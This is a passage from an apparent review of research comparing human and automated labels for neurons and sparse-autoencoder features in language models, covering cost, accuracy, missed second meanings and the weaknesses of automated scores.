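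Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran up to four rounds of revision on each feature's label and then ranked all the labels together. A revised label came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. They present this as a consistent improvement over one-shot labeling, but there were four revised labels for each original, so a revised label would come first 80 percent of the time by chance if all five were equally good. Gemini's and Claude's results are close to that figure, and Claude's covers only 60 features. GPT-4o mini's result is well below it, so its original labels did better than its typical revision.

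The agent may still help, as it clearly did with the French feature. To measure how much, researchers would need to compare its final label with the best of five labels written without experiments. Choi and colleagues showed that extra attempts raise the best score even when no attempt learns from the others.

InterpAgent also searches for features, and here the evidence of time saved is more direct. Other researchers had spent about a day analyzing a small model trained on Python code and identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that their system found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one of the others because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, while the search was for neurons that distinguish between them.

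A newer agent, DAFI, investigates a feature's effects as well as its causes. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes how DAFI can insert every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, to find which ones activate the feature. It can also change the feature's activation and observe which words become more or less likely in the output. When a revision succeeds, DAFI saves the method and can reuse it on other features.

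### What a label costs now

The cost per feature differs greatly between these methods. The table compares their total costs at the scale of EleutherAI's original estimate, assuming each method's cost per feature stays the same.

| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 1.5 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, estimated by EleutherAI in 2024 | $0.13 | $200,000 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | $0.006 | $8,500 |
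| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1, 2024 | $0.0009 | $1,300 |
| Choi and colleagues, best of 25 labels, 2024 | $0.046 | $69,000 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, one label from GPT-4o mini, 2026 | $0.0002 | $300 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini, 2026 | $0.0061 | $9,150 |

The prices don't all cover the same work. Choi and colleagues' figure covers two labels per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative, and the scoring of all 50 candidates. The $0.0002 label comes without a score. Paulo and colleagues estimated the same price in 2025, so the price of a basic label has apparently stopped falling, though it is already so low that it hardly matters.

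A trained explainer requires most of its time and compute before it writes its first label. He et al. needed only one GPU. For the smaller models, each stage of training took about an hour, and preparing the data for each round of feedback took three or four hours.

The most thorough methods are still expensive with the best models. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project that InterpAgent would cost about $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4, the most expensive model they priced. That would be about $186,000 for 1.5 million features, close to EleutherAI's estimate for 2023 methods. The actual cost could be higher, since their projection for GPT-4o mini was about a third of the cost they measured.

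## Whether people write more accurate labels

Half of the labels players wrote on Neuronpedia outscored GPT-4's, but the players could see GPT-4's labels before writing their own. In a fairer test, people and models would write their labels separately. Researchers have published several tests closer to this since 2023, and people did better than models only in OpenAI's.

None of the tests recruited hobbyists like the Neuronpedia players. Most used contractors or researchers. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used survey participants, who labeled features from an image model. Two of the other tests come from work on the automated methods MAIA and SASC (Summarize and Score). MAIA is the agent that experiments on neurons in image models. SASC labels part of a language model by summarizing the short phrases that activate it most.

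| Test | Who wrote the human labels | What they labeled | Scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Contractors | Neurons, number not announced | Apparently GPT-4 | People ahead |
| EleutherAI | One author | 35 SAE features | Llama 3 70B | About equal |
| Paulo and colleagues | Not specified | SAE features, number not given | Llama 3.1 70B and an embedding model | About equal |
| MAIA | Experts with MAIA's tools | About 75 image neurons | GPT-4 | About equal |
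| SASC | Not specified | Features of BERT, number not given | GPT-3 | Model ahead |
| Choi and colleagues | One author, the best of four experts | 100 neurons | Two Llama simulators | Model ahead |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 16 survey participants | 2 image features | The labelers themselves | Model ahead |

### A human lead in 2023 and ties in 2024

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans, meaning the contractors who provided the human baseline. The announcement gives no score or sample size for the contractors' labels, so it is unclear how much better they were. Most of GPT-4's labels scored poorly, so labels could have been better than GPT-4's and still may not have been very accurate.

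OpenAI made the remark while listing ways to raise the simulation score, so GPT-4 probably scored the contractors' labels too. If it did, any bias toward GPT-4's own style of label put the contractors at a disadvantage, and their labels still scored higher.

In July 2024 EleutherAI reported that people and language models wrote similar labels. Co-author Gonçalo Paulo wrote all 35 of the human labels, which are too few to reveal a modest difference. If the scores varied as much as in the group's later paper, the average score for the human labels had a margin of error of about 0.05. That is roughly the difference in score between labels written by a 70-billion-parameter model and those written by an 8-billion-parameter one.

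The later paper, by Paulo and colleagues, also found human and automated labels to be level. These are the median scores:

| Source of the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The embedding score comes from a small model that turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers. A label scores well if the passages that activate the feature are closer to it than the passages that don't. The middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.66 to 0.85 for the human labels and from 0.67 to 0.86 for Llama 70B's, so a difference of 0.01 between their medians means very little.

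According to Atkinson and Feucht, the experts in the MAIA test received the same instructions and tools as MAIA, so they could run their own experiments on each neuron rather than work only from a page of examples. MAIA and an older one-step method labeled 100 neurons in each of three image models, and the experts labeled a random quarter of those neurons.

The scoring then went through four steps for each neuron:

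1. GPT-4 read each of the three labels and wrote 14 image descriptions from it. Seven of these should activate the neuron if the label is right, and seven should have no effect.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 looked at all 42 descriptions and chose the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least.
3. An image generator turned the descriptions into pictures.
4. The researchers recorded how strongly the pictures activated the neuron.

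By this measure, MAIA's labels were often as good as the experts'. But all three labels drew on the same 42 descriptions, so a vague label could benefit from pictures based on a more precise one. This may have made the labels look closer in accuracy than they were.

The researchers also built artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew in advance. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels for these neurons to the ones people had written.

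### Tests in which models came out ahead

SASC's labels outscored human ones for features of BERT, an older language model. An early relative of the SAE had found these features. GPT-3 wrote new texts to fit each label, and the score was:

(average activation on texts that fit the label − average activation on other text) / standard deviation of the activation

A score of 1 means that texts based on the label raise the activation by one standard deviation. Atkinson and Feucht don't say who wrote the human labels or how many features those labels covered. Like other tests that use texts written from the label, this one gives narrow labels higher scores, so a careful person who tried to write a complete label could score lower than an automated labeler for that reason.

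Choi and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Four experts each labeled several neurons, and the one who consistently scored higher, who was one of the authors, went on to label 100. This expert saw the same top-activating texts as the explainer but not its labels, and could score each attempt with the simulator and revise it. On texts not used to choose the labels, the explainer's labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The explainer's label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

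The explainer also wrote 25 labels per neuron, while the expert wrote about three, and only the best from each side went on to the final test. If all 28 labels were equally good and the top one were chosen by chance, it would be the explainer's about 89 percent of the time. The explainer won 75 percent of the time, but testing on new texts added some randomness, which would have pulled the result toward an even split. The expert may therefore have been as good as the explainer, or better, at writing a single label.

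This matters less to someone who just wants an accurate label, because extra attempts by a model are cheap.

The survey by Chiaburu and colleagues is the only one of these tests from after 2024. They don't report the participants' expertise or pay. Each participant looked at five photographs that strongly activated a feature of a model that processes images of birds. A grid divided each photograph into 16 squares, each marked with an activation of 0, 1 or 2. Participants described what the feature responded to, then predicted the activations in ten new photographs. Google's Gemma did both tasks using written captions of the squares instead of the pictures.

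For the feature that responded to branches, the correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.66 for Gemma and 0.51 for the average participant. For the other feature, which responded to water, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.63.

These results are weak evidence about labeling. The survey covered only two features, and participants made predictions from their own labels, so someone with a good label could still score badly by predicting badly. Most participants correctly identified the branches and the water, and Chiaburu and colleagues concluded that predicting was notably harder than labeling. But they had already excluded 5 of the original 21 participants, whose labels for both features were missing or very unspecific, so the human averages leave out the weakest labelers.

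Most other recent work compares automated methods with each other. *SAGE* (2025) tests an agent against Neuronpedia's standard method, with GPT-5 writing the labels for both, and He and colleagues compared their explainer only with other automated ones. When people take part, they usually act as judges rather than write labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) had 100 paid participants rate explanations, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers as judges, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) had people judge example texts without any labels.

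### Whether the scorer favors labels written by models

In most of these tests a language model scored the labels, so a label's score depended partly on how well that model could use it. EleutherAI cautions that people don't always write labels to get high fuzzing and detection scores, and that the labels people find good may need a different measure. Someone writing for a colleague might choose a short phrase and trust the colleague to understand what it covers. A long list of exact words may help the colleague less, but it gives a scoring model more to match.

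EleutherAI describes a feature in the open language model Pythia that makes the model more likely to write words such as "she" and "her". The feature is active on a scattering of function words and punctuation marks. Its correct label is "promotes gendered pronouns", but a scoring model would find this label hard to use because it would have to guess where Pythia was about to write a gendered pronoun, which is much harder than recognizing a topic in a passage.

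The choice of scorer can also affect scores more than the choice between human and Llama 70B labels. When Paulo and colleagues used Llama 8B instead of Llama 70B to score the same labels, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. When Llama 8B wrote the labels and Llama 70B scored them, the median was 0.70. Both drops are several times larger than the 0.01 difference between human and Llama 70B labels. In OpenAI's 2023 work, according to Atkinson and Feucht, even the best simulators were worse than people at predicting activations from a label. Some of the useful detail in the contractors' labels may therefore not have raised their scores.

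Choi and colleagues' test gives a more direct indication of bias. They had trained their simulator on labels by GPT-4o mini, the model behind the explainer, so its training data already included labels of this kind. With the untrained simulator, the average scores fell to 0.38 for the explainer and 0.34 for the expert, and the explainer's wins fell from 75 to 65 out of 100. The trained simulator probably favored the explainer in some close cases, but the explainer's average score was 11 or 12 percent higher than the expert's with both simulators.

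The expert could see the simulator's score for each attempt and was trying to raise it, so EleutherAI's caution about people's aims doesn't explain this result either.

Other results also suggest that the bias is small. In Paulo and colleagues' test, Llama 70B scored its own labels, Claude's and the human ones almost identically. The embedding score, which doesn't use Llama, put Llama's labels slightly behind the other two. This could mean that Llama scored its own labels a little too high, but embedding scores are a crude measure. They correlated with people's ratings of labels at 0.32, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing scores. For MAIA's artificial neurons, human judges saw little difference between MAIA's labels and people's. If the human labels were clearly better and biased scoring had hidden the difference, these judges should have preferred them.

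### Different kinds of mistake

Models tend to write vague labels. In the Neuronpedia game, GPT-4 often proposed a general topic when players had noticed particular words or phrases. Paulo and colleagues found the same problem in Llama 3.1 70B's labels for some of the features active in a randomly chosen sentence. One label began "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and also mentioned identity, community and competition, so it would fit a large share of all nouns. It scored 0.70 on one test and 0.57 on the other, while a clear label about feminine pronouns scored 0.95 and 0.88. Automated scoring can therefore detect at least some vague labels.

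Labels are vague partly because of bad luck on a single attempt, so generating several and keeping the highest-scoring one, as Choi and colleagues did, removes many vague labels if the scorer is reliable.

A model's label may also be vague because the model has too little information. EleutherAI notes that a person studying a feature on Neuronpedia might look at various statistics before writing a label. For the Pythia feature that promotes gendered pronouns, Llama at first identified only function words and punctuation marks. It mentioned female pronouns after it received a list of the words the feature makes more likely. Across many features, however, the extra information did not significantly raise scores.

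People sometimes choose the wrong level of detail. Choi and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to technical terms from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. The explainer and the expert both identified the subject, but the expert's examples included "efficiency", "training" and "outcome measures", which are common in many fields. The expert's label scored 0.74, and the explainer's scored 0.83.

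Some participants in the bird survey recognized the right part of the picture but couldn't decide what mattered about it. One thought the branch feature might be about the bird's habitat or its size. Another couldn't tell what separated medium activations from high ones for the water feature. More detailed labels seemed to help. The feature was inactive in six of the new photographs. Seven of the 16 participants recognized all or almost all of these as inactive, and Gemma recognized four. Chiaburu and colleagues noticed that the seven participants had written more detailed labels than the rest.

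Participants' scores also varied widely. For the branch feature, their standard deviation was 0.15, about the same as the gap between the average participant and Gemma. For the water feature it was 0.31, larger than the gap. The average participant's score and the best of four experts' scores are therefore different measures of what people can do. With this much variation, a typical volunteer's label may not be a good one.

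Experiments don't remove these problems. MAIA could run experiments to test its hypotheses, but people still had to steer it away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from only a few images.

### From GPT-4 to the explainers of 2026

The contractors' lead over GPT-4 was measured with one set of instructions and only on GPT-2 neurons. Researchers now use different models and instructions, and have found better ways to show examples to an explainer. Most now label SAE features, which are easier to describe than neurons. When a feature has one clear meaning, a person has fewer chances to notice something the model missed.

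Explainers have improved too. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched EleutherAI's human labeler in 2024, and in tests by He and colleagues, labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 activated features far more reliably than GPT-4o mini's. He and colleagues did not run the same test on human labels, so a careful person might still match the newest models. But the people whose labels tied with the models' in 2024 were researchers and other experts, who probably label at least as well as most volunteers.

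The lead that people had over models in 2023 may therefore not hold against a good explainer model in 2026, and the later tests suggest it probably doesn't for ordinary features when both see the same examples. A volunteer may still label a particular feature more accurately, especially with more time or information than the model had.

Neuronpedia still displays many older labels by GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Volunteers could probably improve some of these, but so could a newer model.

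## Whether people catch features with several meanings

Supporters of human labelers claim that people notice when a neuron or feature is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things. Players of the Neuronpedia game caught at least one second meaning that GPT-4 had missed. But researchers have also thought that some neurons had one clear meaning when they had several. Some automated methods now search for extra meanings too.

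### How a second meaning disappears

In a standard pipeline, the labeler gives each feature one label and usually sees only the top-activating examples. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), most methods for describing neurons give each neuron a single description.

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 texts in a collection, 700 about subject A and 300 about subject B, and its 20 strongest activations all come from texts about A. An automated explainer given only those 20 texts labels the feature "A". A person shown the same texts would have no reason to doubt the label, because it fits all of them.

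A random sample would almost certainly reveal the problem. Twenty texts drawn at random from the 1,000 would include about six on subject B, and the chance that all 20 would be about A is roughly 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand. B goes unnoticed because texts about it activate the feature less strongly.

Testing the label on the whole collection might not reveal that it misses the second meaning. The label covers 700 of the 1,000 activating texts, so its recall is 0.7. If no other text fits "A", a scoring model that applies the label perfectly makes no mistakes on the inactive texts. Detection accuracy, with equal weight on active and inactive texts, is then (0.7 + 1) / 2 = 0.85, well above the median of about 0.75 in Paulo and colleagues' test. For a feature with no second meaning, a label that missed the weakest 30 percent of texts about A would also score 0.85.

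Examples from the whole range of activation strengths would include some texts about B. But if the instructions still ask for one label, the explainer has to choose between A and B or find a vague phrase that covers both.

### What the Neuronpedia players noticed

Players ran into this problem as soon as the game launched in 2023. One wrote that some neurons seemed to have two separate patterns that "cannot clearly be tied together". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose data the site used, considered polysemantic neurons the core problem with this kind of project. He asked for a button to mark a neuron as a "polysemantic mess". Lin agreed that players needed something other than the skip button, because a skip didn't record that a neuron had too many meanings.

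Another player wanted to list the meanings separately, as in "the letter c in the middle of a word | names of towns near Berlin". Lin replied that "or" would work just as well, since the scorer should give credit for both parts. But Lin wasn't sure whether a neuron with two meanings should have one combined label or two separate popular labels. A combined label would get unwieldy with four or five meanings, and players might submit the same meanings in different orders. Separate labels would need a different voting system.

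In the game, players voted for one label per neuron. Suppose ten players all think "A" and "B" both describe a neuron correctly. If six vote for "A" and four for "B", "A" wins, and anyone who reads only the winning label misses "B". Lin considered ranked-choice voting or letting players select several labels. Ranked-choice voting would help with near-copies such as "banana" and "bananas", but it would still produce a single winner. If players could select every label that fit, "A" and "B" would each get ten votes.

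The scoring gave players little reason to look for a second meaning. If the top-activating texts used for scoring all showed one meaning, adding a second to the label was unlikely to raise its score. One player suggested a variation that would have tested for second meanings directly. The site would show three examples, and the player would pick the odd one out or answer that they were all the same.

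Some players reported second meanings anyway, such as the letter k for the neuron that responds to minutes. In accounts of the game, Lin doesn't say how often this happened.

### The interpretability illusion

People can also see a shared meaning where there isn't one. A new player wondered whether the words in the first puzzle had anything in common, but eventually decided that they suggested "some sort of interpersonal resolution".

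Researchers at Google made a similar mistake with the language model BERT. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot study in which many neurons seemed to have clear meanings, but many of those meanings disappeared when the researchers tried a different collection of text. They then compared four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total: one of questions from Quora, two from Wikipedia, and one from online novels.

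For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A labeler who saw only one of these lists could have written a confident label that did not fit the other two.

To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction in BERT's internal activity, or sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

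| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both judges found a pattern | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The judges rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't imagining most of the patterns they found for neurons. But they found patterns just as often for random directions, which we wouldn't expect to stand for a single concept. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning. Across the four collections, neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

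Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, and similar sentences lie close together. The top sentences in almost any direction come from a small part of one region, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything.

Merging the collections would not have solved the problem. When the researchers compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one collection with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, all ten activations from one collection were stronger than any from the other, so a merged top ten would have included no sentences from the weaker collection, just as the top 20 examples hide subject B.

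The judges also differed. One found 56 patterns per 100 directions and another found 160, so whether a neuron appears to have a second meaning may depend on who looks at it.

The study tested researchers rather than volunteers, and it used neurons rather than SAE features. No language model judged the same sentences, so the results don't show that people are easier to fool than models. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections, which would help both human and automated labelers.

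Experts can recognize polysemantic neurons when the examples show the different meanings. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, Anthropic researchers inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 SAE features by hand. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts, and the features were much easier to interpret.

Experts who look beyond a feature's top examples may not score higher for it. In a project for the SPAR research program's fall 2025 cohort, Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers label SAE features using Neuronpedia's tools. The strongest activations often looked clean, but the weaker ones, which made up over 98 percent of the total, were much noisier. Labels that accounted for this averaged 58 percent on detection across 27 features, against 85 percent for labels from EleutherAI's pipeline. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts'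 labels were more accurate but contained caveats that led the scoring model to make mistakes. However, the experts wrote their labels to meet the project's own definition of a good label, so it isn't surprising that the labels did well by it.

### PRISM and its five labels

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, present a method that writes several labels for each neuron or feature:

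1. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of activations, spread evenly across that range.
2. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the texts into five groups.
3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest texts in each group and writes a label for the group.

In a collection of 100,000 texts, the top 1 percent would include all 1,000 texts that activate the feature in the earlier example. The 300 texts about B would probably form at least one group of their own, and Gemini would label it separately.

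PRISM also calculates a polysemanticity score. It turns the five labels into lists of numbers, s₁ to s₅, and measures the similarity of each pair:

similarity = (sᵢ · sⱼ) / (‖sᵢ‖ × ‖sⱼ‖)

The score is the average over all ten pairs, and it is high when the labels describe much the same thing. A low score suggests several unrelated meanings. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

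To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts based on each label, then compared how strongly the neuron or feature activated on these and on 1,000 other texts. The table shows the average AUC (0.5 is chance) for about 60 neurons or features from each model. The last column gives the scores of labels from earlier methods, which for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's GPT-4 labels.

| What PRISM labeled | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Earlier method's single label |
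|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasize the best of the five labels, which has a better chance of scoring well than a single label. When they gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as GPT-4's single label. PRISM scored well above that, at 0.85, so its labels contain information about the neurons. But a high score for the best label doesn't show that the other four are right, and catching a second meaning requires at least two correct labels.

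The polysemanticity score has a similar weakness. The five labels for a Llama neuron were often hardly more alike than five labels picked at random from different neurons. The neurons may have many meanings, or many of the labels may be wrong. The average of 0.52 in the table makes the second explanation plausible.

Weak activations remain hard to label even with clustering. When PRISM used texts from the lowest quarter of GPT-2 XL's activations, its best label scored 0.69, only slightly more than the 0.65 for other neurons' labels. PRISM also takes about nine minutes per feature on one GPU, more than twice as long as Choi and colleagues' expert spent on each neuron.

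The human evaluation was very small. One co-author labeled the groups of texts for six neurons or features without seeing Gemini's labels, then rated how polysemantic each neuron or feature was. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's scores. For one polysemantic neuron, the person and Gemini both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but only the person mentioned encryption and only Gemini mentioned personal experiences. Because the algorithm had already sorted the texts into groups, the evaluation tested whether a person could name and compare the meanings, but not whether they would have noticed them in an unsorted list.

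### When one meaning counts as several

PRISM writes five labels even for a feature with one meaning, and relies on the polysemanticity score to show that they agree. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of labels vary. GPT-4o drafts broad labels for a neuron and splits them into single conditions. An algorithm groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o then revises a label for each group, using the neuron's activations as feedback. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and just over two in two smaller models. The neurons studied were the most frequently active in each layer, so they may not be typical.

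Some of these meanings overlap. One neuron responds to the names of American college towns, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope's three labels for it are the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. Most people would probably call this one meaning described at three levels of detail. For another neuron, the first draft mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute" as well as several patterns in computer code. The six final labels cover only code and omit calculation, so the method may have lost a distinct meaning while splitting up another.

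Words with several senses cause a different kind of false alarm. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will be active in texts about rivers and texts about money. A method that compares the texts may count two concepts, even though the label "the word 'bank'" fully describes the neuron. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested this with ambiguous words and found that, among neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word.

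SAEs have the same problem. In each layer of GPT-2, between 18 and 32 percent of the active SAE features failed to distinguish senses of the same word, and an SAE four times as large did no better. One feature failed to distinguish the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". A person looking at highlighted words would quickly notice if the same word kept appearing, but a language model given the same highlighting might too.

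An agent can check a suspected second meaning by experiment. *SAGE* describes an agent that starts with four possible explanations for a feature, writes new text to test each, and reports more than one if several survive. For example, it found that a feature for the word "terrestrial" also responded weakly to "aquatic" when the two words appeared in the same list. Averaged over 12 layers in three models, the agent's explanations predicted activations with an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the usual single label. The experiments may account for the whole gain even without the extra meanings, because they also made explanations of single meanings more precise.

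### FADE and the purity score

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, set out to diagnose bad labels rather than write more of them. FADE gives each label four scores:

- Clarity measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness measures whether ordinary texts that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't.
- Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly all fit the label.
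- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about what the label describes.

If a label has high responsiveness but low purity, the feature responds to what the label describes and also to something else. The feature could have a second, unrelated meaning, or the label could be too narrow.

Purity is a statistic called average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

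To calculate it, FADE ranks texts from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each rank j, pⱼ is the share of texts so far that fit the label, and rⱼ is the share of all fitting texts that have appeared so far.

In the earlier example, suppose the top 20 texts are about A, and texts about A and B are spread evenly through the rest. The purity of the label "A" is then about 0.73, so researchers can see that the label is missing something. But if every text about B activates the feature less strongly than every text about A, all 700 texts about A come first. Then pⱼ stays at 1 until rⱼ reaches 1, so purity is 1.0 and the 300 texts about B have no effect. Purity can reveal a second meaning only if some texts with that meaning activate the feature more strongly than some texts with the first.

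Puri and colleagues applied FADE to the labels that Choi and colleagues wrote for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth of labels by simulation score were slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness but worse on purity. Choosing labels by simulation score, as Choi and colleagues did, therefore doesn't reliably avoid labels that miss a second meaning.

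A poor label can also lower a purity score. For SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average purity was 0.60 with Neuronpedia's labels and 0.69 with new labels by Puri and colleagues. Ordinary neurons in that layer averaged 0.61 when labeled by the same method as the new labels, so the SAE features did have somewhat purer meanings.

People checked FADE's results only briefly. Among four layers of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 had the lowest average purity, at 0.43. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons by hand and confirmed that those in layer 12 were highly polysemantic. This supports FADE's result for the layer as a whole, but its scores for individual neurons might still differ from human judgments. The rest of the evaluation used GPT-4o mini to determine whether a text fitted a label.

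### No direct contest between people and models

Nobody seems to have published a test in which people and models search the same unsorted examples for second meanings. The closest is the MAIA test, for which *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) built 85 artificial neurons of three types. Some responded to a single thing, such as stripes, some to either of two things, such as trains or instruments, and some to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash.

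MAIA's labels predicted activations about as well as human experts' labels across all the artificial neurons. This result combines the three types of neuron, so it doesn't show whether MAIA or the experts did better on the neurons with two meanings.

The scoring also did a poor job of testing whether a label was complete, because it relied mainly on pictures generated to match each label. For the neuron that responds to trains or instruments, the label "trains" would produce pictures of trains, all of which should activate it. A labeler who missed the instruments could score almost as well as one who found both.

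Artificial neurons would still be useful for comparing people and models directly, because researchers could count how many of the known meanings each labeler found and how many incorrect ones each added. They could also vary how strongly the second meaning activates the neuron to see when people and models begin to miss it. To test the claim about volunteers, they would need to recruit hobbyists like the Neuronpedia players as well as experts.

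## Errors that automated scores miss

The third claim made for people is that they can check automated scores. This is useful only if the scores miss serious errors that a person could find. Researchers have documented several errors that scores miss. A person can find some of them by looking carefully at the examples, but most show up only in texts that labelers and judges don't normally see, or in an experiment on the model.

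### GPT-4's most confident labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL soon after OpenAI released them, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the best-explained 0.6 percent of the model's neurons by GPT-4's own scoring.

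The researchers read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label describes and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers recorded how many activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found that over 95 percent were valid, and removed the rest.

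Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the test words described by the labels did not activate the neurons. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the test words that activated the neurons fell outside their labels. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, but not to "Thursday". A neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

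The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's labels contained some information. But the simulation score didn't help identify the better labels, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels had high simulation scores, which made a strong correlation unlikely.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI tested each label on five top-activating texts and five random ones, and this label is wrong only on texts that contain "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of finding one among five random texts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

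A person who judged the label on the same ten texts would probably miss the mistake too. A person writing a label might avoid it, because the top examples would all contain "2000" and give no reason to mention 2001. Someone who saw "Wednesday" in every example might hesitate to write "days of the week", but they would still have to run a sentence containing "Thursday" through the model to be certain.

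Vague wording causes other errors. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether the neuron responds to question marks. A person can spot these ambiguities without seeing any examples, but only testing the neuron can show which meaning is right.

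The error rates come from GPT-4's explanations of single neurons in 2023. Single neurons are harder to label than SAE features, so the rates don't show how often a current explainer is wrong. The weakness in the scoring, however, applies more broadly.

### Which scores notice a label that is too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a neuron that responds only to pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table shows the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

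| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a feature activates on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Someone who judges labels using only the top-activating pictures would give "animal" the same perfect mark as "pet", because both labels fit all three pictures. This method measures only recall, because the judge never sees the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which "animal" wrongly covers.

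The researchers used this idea to build two tests of scoring measures. In the first, they took the correct or best label for a neuron and randomly removed about half of the inputs it covered, which made it too narrow. In the second, they added random inputs to the original label until it covered about twice as many, which made it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both tests. The table shows how often the score fell noticeably for real neurons in image and language models.

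| Measure | Where it is used | Score fell when too narrow | Score fell when too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | People judging top-activating inputs | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection with equal numbers of active and inactive texts | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | Some versions of detection and fuzzing | 95% | 59% |
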